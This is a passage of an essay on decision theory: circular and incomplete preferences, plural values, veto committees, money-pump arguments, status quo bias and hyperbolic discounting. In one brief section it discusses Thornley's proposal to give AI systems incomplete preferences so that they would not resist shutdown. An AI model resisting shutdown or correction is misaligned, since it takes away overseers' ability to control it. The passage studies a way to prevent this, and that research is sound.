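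Tversky selected both the people and the gambles, so the experiment shows that persistent circles can occur, but not how common they are. Another possible explanation is that conflicting values govern a person's choices at different times, so her preferences change. Suppose the woman ranks her three jobs by a single value at a time, and each value governs a third of her days. She will choose P over Q on two days out of three, Q over R on two out of three, and R over P on two out of three. She fails Tversky's test, even though her preferences are never circular on any single day.

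This explanation limits how circular the totals can be. The student with the 15 percent figure took $5.00 over $4.50 in 70 percent of trials and $4.50 over $4.00 in 60 percent. If he had a consistent ranking in each trial, he must have held both preferences at once at least 30 percent of the time, so he should have taken $5.00 over $4.00 at least that often. That would be six times out of 20, and he did so three times. Chance could easily account for a shortfall that small, so his choices alone barely distinguish a fixed threshold from a changing ranking. The better evidence for a threshold is that almost all the violations fell where Tversky had predicted them, and that one student described the rule in an interview afterwards. Asked whether it might lead to circles, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

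Tversky also proved that threshold rules are not the only rules that can produce intransitive preferences. Suppose an agent compares two options one dimension at a time, gives each difference some weight, and adds up the results. With three or more dimensions, her preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if the weight is strictly proportional to the difference on each dimension, in which case a weighted sum would have given the same answers. (With two dimensions, the weights can follow any curve that has the same shape on both, up to a change of unit.) Majority voting is an extreme departure from proportionality, since it counts only which way each difference points. The woman's rule with the stranger also departs from it, because a cost of 1 counts for nothing and a cost of 2 decides the choice.

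Tversky doubted that using such a rule was irrational. When he confronted the participants in a second experiment with their own circles, one said he must have made a mistake somewhere, but after hearing the threshold rule he called it "a reasonable way to make choices". Weighing everything takes effort, and a shortcut may come close to a person's true preferences as long as nobody arranges the options to exploit it, as Tversky had done on purpose. On this view the circle is a bias, but a minor one given the effort the shortcut saves. This assumes that the agent has true preferences that the shortcut can approximate. If the woman has no exchange rate between her money and the stranger's, her rule isn't approximating anything, and the circle is just how she handles the two values.

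### Arrow's theorem inside one person

Around 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that, within certain limits, no acceptable voting rule can avoid the cycle. His theorem is about voters, but it applies equally to a person whose values each rank the options. It covers rules that combine several rankings of three or more options into one complete and transitive ranking, whatever the original rankings are. Arrow added two conditions. If every original ranking places x above y, the final ranking must do so too. And the final order of x and y must depend only on how the original rankings order x and y, not on where they place a third option. The only rules that meet all these requirements are dictatorships, in which the ranking of one particular voter or value always prevails.

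The three jobs show why a rule that treats all values and all jobs alike must fail. In each pair, two values favour one job and the third favours the other, and the pairs differ only in which values and jobs are involved. The rule must therefore settle all three pairs in the same way. If it follows the majority, she gets the cycle. If it follows the minority, she gets the cycle in reverse. Otherwise all three pairs are ties, and the rule doesn't help her choose. Arrow's theorem also shows that favouring some values over others doesn't solve the problem, unless one value alone determines the ranking.

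An agent can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. She could rank one job above another only when all her values agree, which avoids cycles but leaves many pairs unranked. Or she could score each job by giving it a point, on each value, for every job it beats. This ranks the jobs on any menu, but it makes her prone to menu effects. Suppose she has two offers, S and T, and S is better on two values and T on the third. S wins by 2 points to 1. Then offers U and V arrive. Two of her values rank the four jobs S, T, U, V, and the third ranks them T, U, V, S. S now has 3 + 3 + 0 = 6 points and T has 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so she switches to T, although S and T compare on each value exactly as they did before.

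The natural reply is that one person isn't a committee. Arrow's rules use only the order of the options under each value, partly because many economists doubted that anyone could compare one person's strength of feeling with another's. But the woman can surely ask herself whether the extra pay at P matters more to her than the extra distance from her family. Suppose the scores from 1 to 3 measure how much better one job is than another, and she weights closeness twice as heavily as pay or good done. Then P totals 7, Q totals 9 and R totals 8, so the cycle disappears.

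She doesn't even need exact weights. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) finds that when a society can compare people's welfare only roughly, even very weak assumptions about comparability can narrow the possibilities a good deal. The same seems to hold inside one person. Suppose the woman is sure only that closeness (weight f) matters to her at least as much as pay (p), and pay at least as much as the good done (g). Q's lead over P is 2f − p − g, and its lead over R is f + p − 2g. Both are positive unless all three weights are equal, in which case both are zero. So she should take Q, though whether P or R comes second remains open.

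So having several values doesn't force anyone into cycles. But the reply is least helpful to people with plural values, who find no answer when they ask how much pay a year of distance is worth. Some of them may still be able to roughly rank their values by weight, which may be enough for a particular choice.

### A bargain between two criteria

The points rule above shifted the woman's choice when new offers arrived. Psychologists have repeatedly found two such shifts. In the attraction effect, people become more likely to choose an option when the experimenter adds another that is clearly inferior to it. In the compromise effect, they become more likely to choose an option when a new, more extreme one puts it in the middle. *Reason-based choice* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2012) derives both effects from a bargain between two criteria that the agent can't trade off against each other.

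Their rule scores each option on each criterion by counting how many other options on the menu it beats. The agent chooses the option whose lower score is highest. Suppose the criteria are pay and good done, and the woman has offers from a bank, which pays 90,000 dollars and does little good, and a school, which pays 60,000 and does much more. We then add a third offer, either from a second school, which pays 50,000 and does a little less good than the first, or from a relief agency, which pays 40,000 and does the most good.

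| Jobs on offer | Bank (pay, good) | School (pay, good) | Added job (pay, good) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, school | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | none | tie |
| Bank, school, second school | 2, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 | school |
| Bank, school, relief agency | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | school |

With only the bank and the first school to choose from, each job has a lower score of 0, so she could take either. The second school is worse than the first on both criteria, but adding it raises the first school's lower score to 1 and leaves the bank's at 0, so she takes the first school, which is the attraction effect. Adding the relief agency instead makes the first school the middle option on both criteria, again with a lower score of 1 against 0 for the others, which is the compromise effect. Real choices are similar, as De Clippel and Eliaz report that people usually split about evenly between the original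 two options, and that most of them choose the favoured one when a third appears.

The agent can carry out the procedure more intuitively by first asking whether one option is best on both criteria. If none is, she looks for one in the top two on both, then in the top three, and so on, as two negotiators might each give ground step by step. Using the lower score matters because if she added the two scores instead, the bank, the school and the relief agency would each have 2 points and she would have no reason to compromise, though she would still show the attraction effect.

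Whether this is a bias depends on her preferences before the third job was offered. In de Clippel and Eliaz's model, the school was acceptable to her from the start, and the new offer broke a tie. Her values did not settle the choice, so she hasn't gone against them, even though a recruiter could steer her with a decoy. But if on reflection she had an exchange rate between her values that favoured the bank, the decoy has led her to a worse choice by her own standards.

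Some menu effects start from a clear preference rather than a tie. Green and Hojman (2015), in *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions*, discuss a dictator game in which the dictator can keep all of a dollar, 75 cents of it, or 50. She picks the larger amount from any two of these options, but with all three available she keeps 75 cents. In their model each of her preferences has a weight. Say the selfish ranking has a weight of 0.6 and the generous one, which is its reverse, has 0.4. In any pair the selfish ranking wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Suppose that with three options a first place is worth one point, a second place 0.7 and a last place nothing. Keeping everything then has a weighted score of 0.6 and an even split 0.4, but keeping 75 cents wins with 0.7 because it comes second in both rankings.

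Green and Hojman prove that two preferences combined in this way can never produce a cycle among three options, because the heavier ranking determines the choice in every pair and that ranking is transitive. The rule "take the kinder option unless it costs me more than 1" does cycle with two values, but only because it uses the size of the cost. Green and Hojman's agent uses only the order of the options and the weights of the rankings.

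### How many values would explain anything?

Plural values can explain cycles, decoys and compromises, but N − 1 rankings can explain any behaviour over N options. Kalai and colleagues' short proof starts with any option b that the agent does not choose from the full menu. For each of the other N − 1 options, it uses a ranking that puts that option first and b second. If the agent chooses something other than b, the ranking headed by her choice explains it. If she chooses b, the menu must be missing at least one option, because she does not choose b from the full menu. In the ranking headed by a missing option, b is the best of what remains.

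Suppose that she takes P when all three jobs are on offer, and let b be Q. The two rankings are then P, Q, R and R, Q, P. The first accounts for her taking P over Q, Q over R, and P from the full menu, and the second accounts for her taking R over P. We set up the example so that a majority vote among three values produced these choices. An analyst who saw only the choices could just as well report two values, each determining her choices on different occasions.

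The number of rankings needed to account for someone's choices doesn't reveal how the person makes them. Someone who always orders the second-cheapest wine has one simple ranking in mind, but Kalai and colleagues show that an account in terms of switching rankings needs log₂ N of them, rounded up, for a list of N wines, or three for a list of eight. For a voter who always picks the median of 10,000 candidates on a left-right scale, such an account needs more than 9,400 rankings. Kalai and colleagues remark that two directly opposed rankings that the voter tries to balance every time would explain this behaviour better. De Clippel and Eliaz's bargaining model works this way. It selects the option whose lower score across the two rankings is highest, which is the median when the rankings are opposite.

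Specifying how the values combine doesn't by itself make the theory testable. Green and Hojman prove that almost every monotonic rule can produce any pattern of choice, given suitable weights. A rule is monotonic if an option that is already chosen stays chosen when weight shifts to rankings that place it higher. Their argument starts from an agent who gives every ranking equal weight, so that all options tie in every menu. Small changes in the weights can then break each tie in favor of whichever option the analyst needs. With four options, the analyst can adjust the weights on 24 rankings and has only 17 gaps between options to control across all the menus.

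Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, reach a similar conclusion for models in which an agent contains several subagents, or selves. Even a complete theory of how the selves' preferences combine typically has no testable implications unless the number of selves is also limited. They measure how irrational a pattern of choice is by counting how often it violates the condition that removing unchosen options should not change the choice. The number of selves guaranteed to be enough to explain the pattern grows in proportion to the number of violations. The working version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2008), puts the figure for one large class of models at no more than five selves ("reasons") per violation ("mistake").

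Saying that the woman has several values does not by itself explain a decoy's effect on her, because a different set of values would have explained her choice equally well if the decoy had pushed her towards the bank instead. The explanation may still be true, since people may well have many motives, but her choices can't count as evidence for it until someone specifies which values she has, or at least how many, and how they combine.

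Because so many explanations fit her choices, it is also hard to say what would be good for her. In *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, Green and Hojman (2007) characterise all the sets of preferences that could have produced the observed choices, and from these they calculate bounds on how much a change would raise or lower the agent's welfare. As a simplified example, suppose the dictator has only the selfish and the generous ranking, and that second place among three is worth 0.7. She keeps the larger amount whenever she has two options, so the selfish ranking's weight is above 0.5. She keeps 75 cents when she has all three options, so that weight is below 0.7. Swapping the 75 cents for the whole dollar would therefore be an improvement according to between 50 and 70 percent of her preferences, by weight. Weaker assumptions, such as allowing more rankings or leaving the value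 of second place open, would widen this range.

### What makes the explanation testable again

With only 24 possible records of choice over three options, we can count how many each assumption leaves standing.

| What the analyst assumes | Records that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Any number of rankings with any weights, under almost any monotonic rule | 24 |
| At most two rankings, not named in advance, under a monotonic rule | 12 |
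| One ranking, not named in advance | 6 |
| The selfish and the generous ranking, with unknown weights, under a monotonic rule | 4 |
| One ranking, named in advance | 1 |

A limit of two rankings rules out half the records, namely the six with a cycle and the six in which the agent chooses from the full menu the option it rejected in both pairs. Naming the values beforehand rules out more. An economist who names selfishness and generosity, and says how each ranks the options, makes a claim that is easier to refute than the claim that the agent has some single ranking, to be inferred from the data. A theory of plural values can therefore be stricter than the textbook theory of rational choice, provided its author specifies the values and their rankings first.

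Admitting only values that respect an obvious order among options also makes a theory testable. If more safety and better mileage are always good, such a theory can't explain someone who picks a car that is worse on both and otherwise identical. Green and Hojman also discuss restoring testability by requiring the agent to combine her values consistently across menus. If an option's score in a large menu depends only on how much support it has against each rival in turn, she can never choose an option that loses every pairwise contest when another option wins them all. The equal-step points rule, under which the woman switched from S to T, has this property and is one of the rare monotonic rules that cannot produce every pattern.

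*Revealed preferences with plural motives* (Silva-Leander and Seth, 2017) considers many people at once. It models each person as having a self-interested and a moral motive, and calculates how likely it is that self-interest lay behind a shared decision, assuming that different people's self-interested motives are independent. If there is a 60 percent chance that one person's choice served her own interest, the chance that this holds for all of three people who agree is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, so wide agreement makes a purely selfish explanation less likely. This conclusion depends on the independence assumption. Neighbours who all want their own road repaired have interests that coincide, so applying the calculation to them would suggest a moral motive that they may not have.

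Tversky's second experiment is a good model of how to test such an explanation on individuals, because he specified the values and the rule before collecting the choices that could contradict them. He asked 36 undergraduates to choose between pairs of college applicants who differed in intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill, and told them that ability mattered most. Fifteen of them tended to ignore small gaps in ability and follow large ones. For each of these students, he estimated the threshold at which a gap in ability began to decide the choice. He then designed new applicants so that neighbours differed in ability by less than the threshold and the extremes by more. About two weeks later, the students chose between the new applicants. Their choices ran in a circle in 30.7 percent of the triples, compared with 30.2 percent expected under the threshold rule and 19.9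 percent expected from people with transitive preferences who sometimes waver.

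## Values that can veto each other

When the woman compared three jobs by majority vote among her values, she always ended up with the job she heard about last. If each value had a veto instead, she would switch only to a job that was no worse than her current one on pay, good done or closeness to her family. Every swap among P, Q and R makes at least one of these worse, so she would keep whichever job she heard about first. The friend who thought she was biased towards novelty would now think she was biased towards what she already has.

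Two values are enough to show how the rule works. Each pair gives the woman's payoff followed by a stranger's, and she starts with (5, 5). She refuses (8, 2) because the stranger would lose 3, and (2, 8) because she would lose 3 herself. She accepts (6, 6), which is better for both. If she had started with (8, 2), though, she would have refused (5, 5) and even (6, 6).

What she ends up with therefore depends on the order of the offers. If she holds (4, 2), she accepts whichever of (8, 2) and (5, 5) comes first and then refuses the other. Someone who saw her keep (8, 2) on Monday and (5, 5) on Tuesday might conclude that she had grown more generous, although her values and her rule had stayed the same.

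No utility function fits these choices. If refusing to swap in either direction meant indifference, (8, 2) would have the same utility as both (5, 5) and (6, 6). But those two can't have the same utility, because she prefers (6, 6). She keeps (8, 2) even when the alternative improves from (5, 5) to (6, 6), which an indifferent agent would not do, so her preferences are incomplete.

### A committee that must agree

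*Why Subagents?* (2019), by John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, gives the best-known account of such preferences in terms of subagents. It describes someone who prefers any topping to plain cheese pizza, and pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone, but who won't trade one of these toppings for the other. An analyst could give each pizza a number so that whenever he has a preference, the pizza he prefers has the higher number. But either pepperoni or mushroom could have the higher number, so this treats his preference between them as a hidden fact. Wentworth thinks some systems have no such hidden preference, only a real preference for keeping what they have.

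Wentworth models the pizza eater as a committee of two. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms, and the committee makes a change only if neither member objects. He claims that such a committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycle. The minimum number of members is the "order dimension" of the preferences, which is the smallest number of rankings such that the agent prefers B to A exactly when B is higher in all of them. A complete ranking has order dimension 1. The pizza eater's preferences have order dimension 2, as do the woman's over pairs of payoffs. If the pizza eater also wanted olives in the same way, he would need a third committee member.

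The order dimension doesn't determine the members' rankings. If the woman can't rank three jobs at all, any of the six possible rankings, paired with its reverse, will represent her. But whatever her values are, a unanimous committee never trades A for B, B for C and C for A when each trade is a strict improvement, so a single such cycle would refute the model.

Wentworth left gambles as an open conjecture, but decision theorists had already proved similar results for preferences at a single moment. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) drops completeness from a standard set of axioms and shows that a set of expected-utility functions represents preferences that satisfy the rest. The agent weakly prefers one gamble to another exactly when every function in the set assigns it at least as high a value. Nau gives three reasons for dropping completeness. An observer may have only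 partial information about the agent's preferences, the agent may be unable to make fine distinctions, or there may be several decision makers who disagree. Only the last resembles a committee, so a good fit to a set of utility functions is weak evidence that an agent has multiple values.

Wentworth also uses the committee to explain choices that depend on history. His example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston if he came from Washington, and Boston to New York if he came from Philadelphia. The contradiction disappears if the description of each city includes the route. The traveller has no preference between "New York via Washington" and "New York via Philadelphia", because he can never swap one for the other. This is redescription again, and it has the same drawback as before. Wentworth hypothesises that humans behave roughly like such a committee, mainly because people's choices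 seem to depend so much on their past.

### Trading into a loss

An agent with gaps in its ranking can lose out if it trades too readily. Suppose the woman accepts any swap unless she prefers what she already has. She gives up (5, 5) for (8, 2), since she ranks neither above the other, and then gives up (8, 2) for (4, 4) for the same reason. Both she and the stranger end up worse off than they started.

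This is a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes such arguments as attempts to show that an agent who breaks some rule of rationality would end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. The stamp collector's cyclic preferences required every trade, whereas the woman's only permitted hers, so she could have stopped at any point without acting against them. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson argues that the money pump against intransitive preferences like the collector's fails if a rational agent may have incomplete ones like the woman's.

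The veto rule protects her because she refuses the first swap. The philosopher Elliott Thornley offers a less rigid policy in a comment on Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Under this policy, the woman may trade across a gap, but she never takes anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up (5, 5) for (8, 2), she refuses (4, 4). She loses nothing by refusing, because she doesn't prefer (4, 4) to (8, 2). The policy requires her to remember which options she has turned down, and it produces another apparent inconsistency. She may swap (8, 2) for (4, 4) if she received (8, 2) as a gift, but not if she gave up (5, 5) for it.

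The veto rule also has a drawback. Suppose accepting (8, 2) would have led to an offer of (6, 6). Under the veto rule, she refuses the first swap and stays at (5, 5), though making both swaps would have left her and the stranger better off.

### The pizza contract

In 2019 Wentworth wrote that an agent with incomplete preferences does not necessarily follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse by the agent's own standards than another available strategy. The AI researcher Nate Soares later persuaded him that this was wrong. Wentworth and Lorell explain Soares's argument using the example of two people, John and David, who share a pizza and must agree on any change.

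| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni. They could agree in advance to give up these vetoes, which would let them move from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni.

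A fixed agreement might be unfair to David if chances to leave anchovy came up much more often than chances to reach it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore have each man give up his veto with some probability, and they set the two probabilities so that the chance of ending with anchovy stays the same as before. The agreement then only replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni ones.

Suppose they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely sequences of offers. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 2/3, the expected results are as follows.

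| Final pizza | Both keep their vetoes | Both give up their vetoes | Randomised contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 |

The randomised contract turns three mushroom pizzas in 64 into pepperoni and changes nothing else. With the utilities above, each man's expected utility rises from 207/64 to 210/64. The fixed contract also helps both, but David gains only 1/64, and he would be worse off if his utility for anchovy were 3.9 instead of 3. The randomised contract would still help him, because its benefit depends only on both men preferring pepperoni to mushroom.

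Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a gain is available whenever an agent prefers B to A and can't rank C against either. The woman's preferences have this form, with (5, 5) as A, (6, 6) as B and (8, 2) as C. They show that if no three options form this pattern, a utility function fits the preferences anyway, provided the agent may keep what it has when two options tie. They conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable, since an agent with them gains by committing itself to more complete ones. For instance, the woman might set up a monthly standing order for the charity and allow herself to walk past collectors without guilt.

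Wentworth and Lorell call the argument intuitive, not fully rigorous, and name several assumptions behind it. John and David choose between their current pizza and a new one, so they never have to decide on a swap between two specified toppings. If they did, they might want a mushroom pizza just because nearby vegetarians would trade them sausage for it, and the argument would have to use these trading values, which change as time runs out or news arrives. The two men also ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract, which Wentworth and Lorell find odd in a person but reasonable if a designer, or evolution, sets the preferences beforehand. The men must also have the same beliefs about which offers will come. If they disagree, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, though they could perhaps use bets to reach a deal.

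### Planning without a contract

Thornley had proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they would not resist being shut down. That proposal might not work if incomplete preferences tend to become complete. He replied that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, which he called a "myopic veto rule". An agent that looks ahead sees that (8, 2) leads to (6, 6) and accepts the first swap. It needs no contract, and it still has no preference between (8, 2) and (5, 5).

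An agent that can't see ahead will sometimes miss (6, 6). But it doesn't know what it has missed, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences. Thornley compares this with failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won. On his view, the contract argument applies only when someone with foresight sets the preferences of an agent that lacks it.

Even then, he adds, the designer needs to know something about the offers to come. Suppose the agent can't rank A against B and will choose one. Half the time, choosing A means missing an improved A, and half the time, choosing B means missing an improved B. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so making it always choose A or always choose B would not help.

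Wentworth answered that looking ahead isn't enough, because real agents rarely know which trades will come. When John and David consider swapping mushroom for anchovy, they don't know whether anyone will later offer pepperoni. Thornley replied that the agent can treat the first swap as a gamble. Suppose the woman can either keep (5, 5) or take (8, 2) with a 50% chance that she can later swap it for (6, 6). If she has no preference between these options, he sees nothing wrong with choosing either.

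Another participant in the discussion disagreed, arguing that she should take the gamble because it may turn out better than keeping (5, 5) and can't turn out worse. The gamble turns out better if she gets the chance to swap, and otherwise the two results are unranked. Thornley objects that this principle leads to cyclic preferences. Three gambles on the roll of a die illustrate his point.

| Gamble | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
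|---|---|---|---|
| First | (6, 6) | (8, 2) | (5, 5) |
| Second | (5, 5) | (6, 6) | (8, 2) |
| Third | (8, 2) | (5, 5) | (6, 6) |

The first gamble gives a better result than the second if the die shows 1 or 2, and on other rolls the woman can't rank their results. The principle therefore implies that she should prefer the first gamble to the second and, by the same reasoning, the second to the third and the third to the first. But each gamble gives her the same one in three chance of each result, so the principle is too strong. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) is part of ongoing philosophical work on which dominance rules apply to incomplete preferences.

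Thornley argued largely from examples, and Petersen (2023) gave a general proof in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The agent in his proof considers whole plans and discards any that it ranks below another, along with any that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one. If several remain, it avoids any plan that was worse than another at an earlier stage, then picks freely from the rest. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain by its own standards. The proof covers choices under uncertainty and requires only that no cycle of preferences contain a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity.

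The woman's choices show how this differs from the veto rule. In both columns of the table below, she starts with (5, 5), and she gets the second offer only if she accepts the first.

| Rule | Offers (8, 2), then (4, 4) | Offers (8, 2), then (6, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any swap she does not disprefer | ends with (4, 4) | ends with (6, 6) |
| Accept a swap only if no value objects | keeps (5, 5) | keeps (5, 5) |
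| Petersen's rule | (5, 5) or (8, 2) | (8, 2) or (6, 6) |

Under Petersen's rule, she has to leave (5, 5) in the second case, because a plan that ends with (6, 6) beats staying. Attachment to the status quo therefore comes from the short-sighted veto, and an agent can have the same incomplete preferences without that attachment.

Petersen also argues that a long series of choices would not gradually close the gaps if the agent has beliefs about all the choices it may face, because it picks freely among the acceptable plans at the start and then carries one out. If options appear that the agent had never considered, some gaps can close, but he proves a limit on how many. For example, someone who can compare trips within a city but not between cities would narrow her options to the best trip in each city, and the choice among those would stay open however many trips were added.

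This limit assumes that if A is comparable with B, and B with C, then A is comparable with C. The woman's preferences don't satisfy this assumption, because she can rank (5, 5) against (9, 9), and (9, 9) against (8, 2), but not (5, 5) against (8, 2). The same will be true of most agents whose values have vetoes, since they can prefer an offer that is good enough on every value to each of two options that they can't rank against each other. Petersen's proof about sure losses and gains doesn't use the assumption, so it still applies to her.

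Wentworth raised a different objection in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete, so he thought Petersen had only made the agent close the gaps at the start. Petersen replied that picking an option is not the same as preferring it. Suppose the woman picks (8, 2) from a menu that also contains (5, 5) and (6, 6). If she faces the same menu again, she may pick (6, 6). She isn't indifferent between the two either, since improving (8, 2) to (9, 3) would not guarantee that she chose it over (6, 6). As the philosopher Isaac Levi stressed, people can decide without resolving the conflict behind the decision. Wentworth was concerned with what the agent actually does, and over a single run of choices it may look just like an agent with a utility function. The difference Petersen describes would appear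 only if the agent faced the choice again or on slightly different terms.

These replies refute the claim that only utility maximisers avoid dominated strategies. A narrower claim still holds: a short-sighted agent with vetoes misses gains, and anyone who sets its rules in advance, with a fair idea of the offers to come, can often improve its results by closing some of the gaps in its preferences. People who make rules for their own future conduct are sometimes in that position. Thornley and Petersen show that an agent can safely keep its gaps, but not that it will. Thornley admits that an agent may be indifferent to closing a gap, since turning it into a preference leads to no choice that the agent now disprefers. He calls this "a serious limitation" of his proposal.

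### Status quo bias: veto or loss aversion?

People often keep what they have even when they would not have chosen it if starting from scratch. Economists call this status quo bias and usually explain it by loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Suppose the woman adds up the changes in her own payoff and the stranger's, but counts every loss double. From (5, 5), she scores (8, 2) as 3 − 6 = −3 and refuses it. She refuses (2, 8) for the same reason and accepts (6, 6). She made the same choices under the veto rule.

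A larger gain can distinguish loss aversion from an absolute veto, but not from every committee with vetoes. If the woman holds (5, 5) and someone offers her (12, 4), loss aversion gives 7 − 2 = 5, so she accepts. Under an absolute veto she refuses, because the stranger loses 1. Most people would probably accept, which counts against a veto that no gain can overcome. But each committee member could value both payoffs. Suppose one counts the woman's payoff twice and the stranger's once, and the other does the reverse. Both now approve (12, 4), and one still objects to (8, 2). This committee accepts a loss to one side only if the other side gains at least twice as much, which is exactly the loss-averse agent's rule, so no record of swaps away from a status quo could distinguish the two.

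The models do come apart when she holds neither option. Suppose she chooses between (5, 5) and (x, 2), and the experimenter varies x.

| What she holds | Loss aversion | Committee of two |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | switches to (x, 2) if x is above 11 | switches to (x, 2) if x is above 11 |
| (x, 2) | switches to (5, 5) if x is below 6.5 | switches to (5, 5) if x is below 6.5 |
| Neither | takes (x, 2) if x is above 8, otherwise (5, 5) | has no settled choice if x is between 6.5 and 11 |

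With nothing to lose, the loss-averse woman simply adds up the payoffs and changes her choice at 8. The committee disagrees over the whole range from 6.5 to 11, so she may choose differently from one occasion to the next, and a small bonus won't settle the matter. (This assumes that a woman who holds neither option sees both as gains. If she already expects to get one of them, she may treat giving it up as a loss.)

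An experimenter could randomly assign people to one of the three conditions in the table and later put each of them through the other two. Wavering alone would prove little, because people with complete preferences also waver when two options are close. The committee model predicts more specifically that people with the widest unsettled range when they hold nothing will also demand the most to give up what they have. Loss aversion does not predict this. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, propose measures of how incomplete a person's preferences are and ways to elicit them that give people an incentive to answer truthfully. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, show that aggregate choice data can sometimes refute the hypothesis that everyone has complete preferences, and apply their methods to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio.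 However, their approach tests for incompleteness in general, not specifically for vetoes.

The result would also help show whether her attachment to the status quo is a bias. Suppose x is 9. If she is loss-averse, she chooses (9, 2) when she holds neither option but refuses to give up (5, 5) for it, so her refusal contradicts her own ranking. If she endorses that ranking on reflection, the refusal is a mistake. If she has a committee's preferences, she has no such ranking, and keeping (5, 5) is a permissible response to a conflict she has not settled.

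Loss aversion can also explain some reluctance that the committee can't. Suppose she is offered a coin toss in which she wins 15 dollars or loses 10, and the stranger has nothing at stake. Both members of the committee approve, because her expected gain is 2.50 dollars and nobody else is affected. But if she weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, she refuses. Many people turn down bets like this, so a conflict between self-interest and concern for others can't be the whole explanation of status quo bias. An analyst could also give a veto to a third value, such as security, but would have to name it in advance. The veto model is most plausible where people hesitate even though they don't already have any of the options, and where the options set one of their values against another.

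## Values that take turns and values that change

A committee with vetoes consults every member before each choice, but people don't seem to consult all their values every time. The woman hardly thinks about the charity while she is buying shoes, and with the collector in front of her she may think about little else. If she acts on one value at the door and another on the pavement, she can give one day and cross the street the next without any change in her values. But she would do the same two things if she had stopped caring about the charity overnight. Taking her back to the door would distinguish the two cases, because she would give again only if her values hadn't changed.

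### Values that wait for an occasion

On one account, most preferences are latent most of the time and become salient when something threatens them. Few people think about breathing until they are short of air. The woman's picture of herself as generous may have no effect on her shopping, but refusing a man to his face would threaten it, so it governs what she does at the door. If she refuses anyway, guilt keeps it on her mind and may lead her to give somewhere else. The account therefore predicts that values will roughly alternate, with the one that has just lost more likely to prevail next time.

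In 2022, the AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, which explains where such values might come from. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in contexts like the ones that formed it. When several shards are active at once, each makes the kind of plan that used to lead to its reward more likely. Pope and Turner compare this to bidding.

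If the woman learned generosity from grateful faces, she should become generous when she sees the collector's face, but not when she gets an envelope in the post. Under the theory, values can switch quickly when the context changes, and can change slowly when new rewards strengthen only some shards. But the theory is verbal and has no rule for calculating how strong a shard will be in a new situation.

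The psychologists Max Bazerman, Ann Tenbrunsel and Kimberly Wade-Benzoni proposed a simpler model in 1998, with a "want self" that seeks what feels good now and a "should self" that follows the person's considered view. They argued that the want self tends to prevail when people judge one option by itself, and the should self when they compare several options side by side. That rule is easier to test, provided someone first decides which self favours which act. This isn't obvious for the woman at the door, who may give because she thinks she should or because she wants the discomfort to end.

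### A reversal that comes with time

Nearness in time is the best-studied context of this kind. Suppose that once every 30 days the woman has some spare money, which she can spend on an evening out or send to the charity. The evening would be worth 60 to her, on some scale of satisfaction, as soon as she had it. The gift would be worth 100, but only ten days later, when the charity writes to tell her what it did with the money. She discounts hyperbolically, which means that the present value of a reward is

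value on arrival / (1 + k × delay),

where k measures her impatience. If k is 0.1 and the delay is in days, her preference reverses five days before the evening.

| Days until the evening | Present value of the evening | Present value of the gift | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 25 | the gift |
| 10 | 30 | 33.3 | the gift |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | neither |
| 0 | 60 | 50 | the evening |

She has learned nothing new, and her impatience is the same throughout. Exponential discounting, economists' standard formula, cannot produce this reversal because it reduces a reward's value by the same proportion for each day of delay. If a reward loses half its value with every ten days of delay, the evening is worth 60 and the gift 50 on the night, and 15 and 12.5 twenty days earlier, so a woman who discounted this way would never have planned to give.

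In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, Ainslie (2012) reviews experiments that found such reversals in people and pigeons. He calls a choice impulsive if the person temporarily prefers an option that is poorer by her usual standards. The woman prefers the gift on about 25 days out of every 30, so by that definition choosing the evening is impulsive. But treating the preference she holds most of the time as her standard is a normative assumption.

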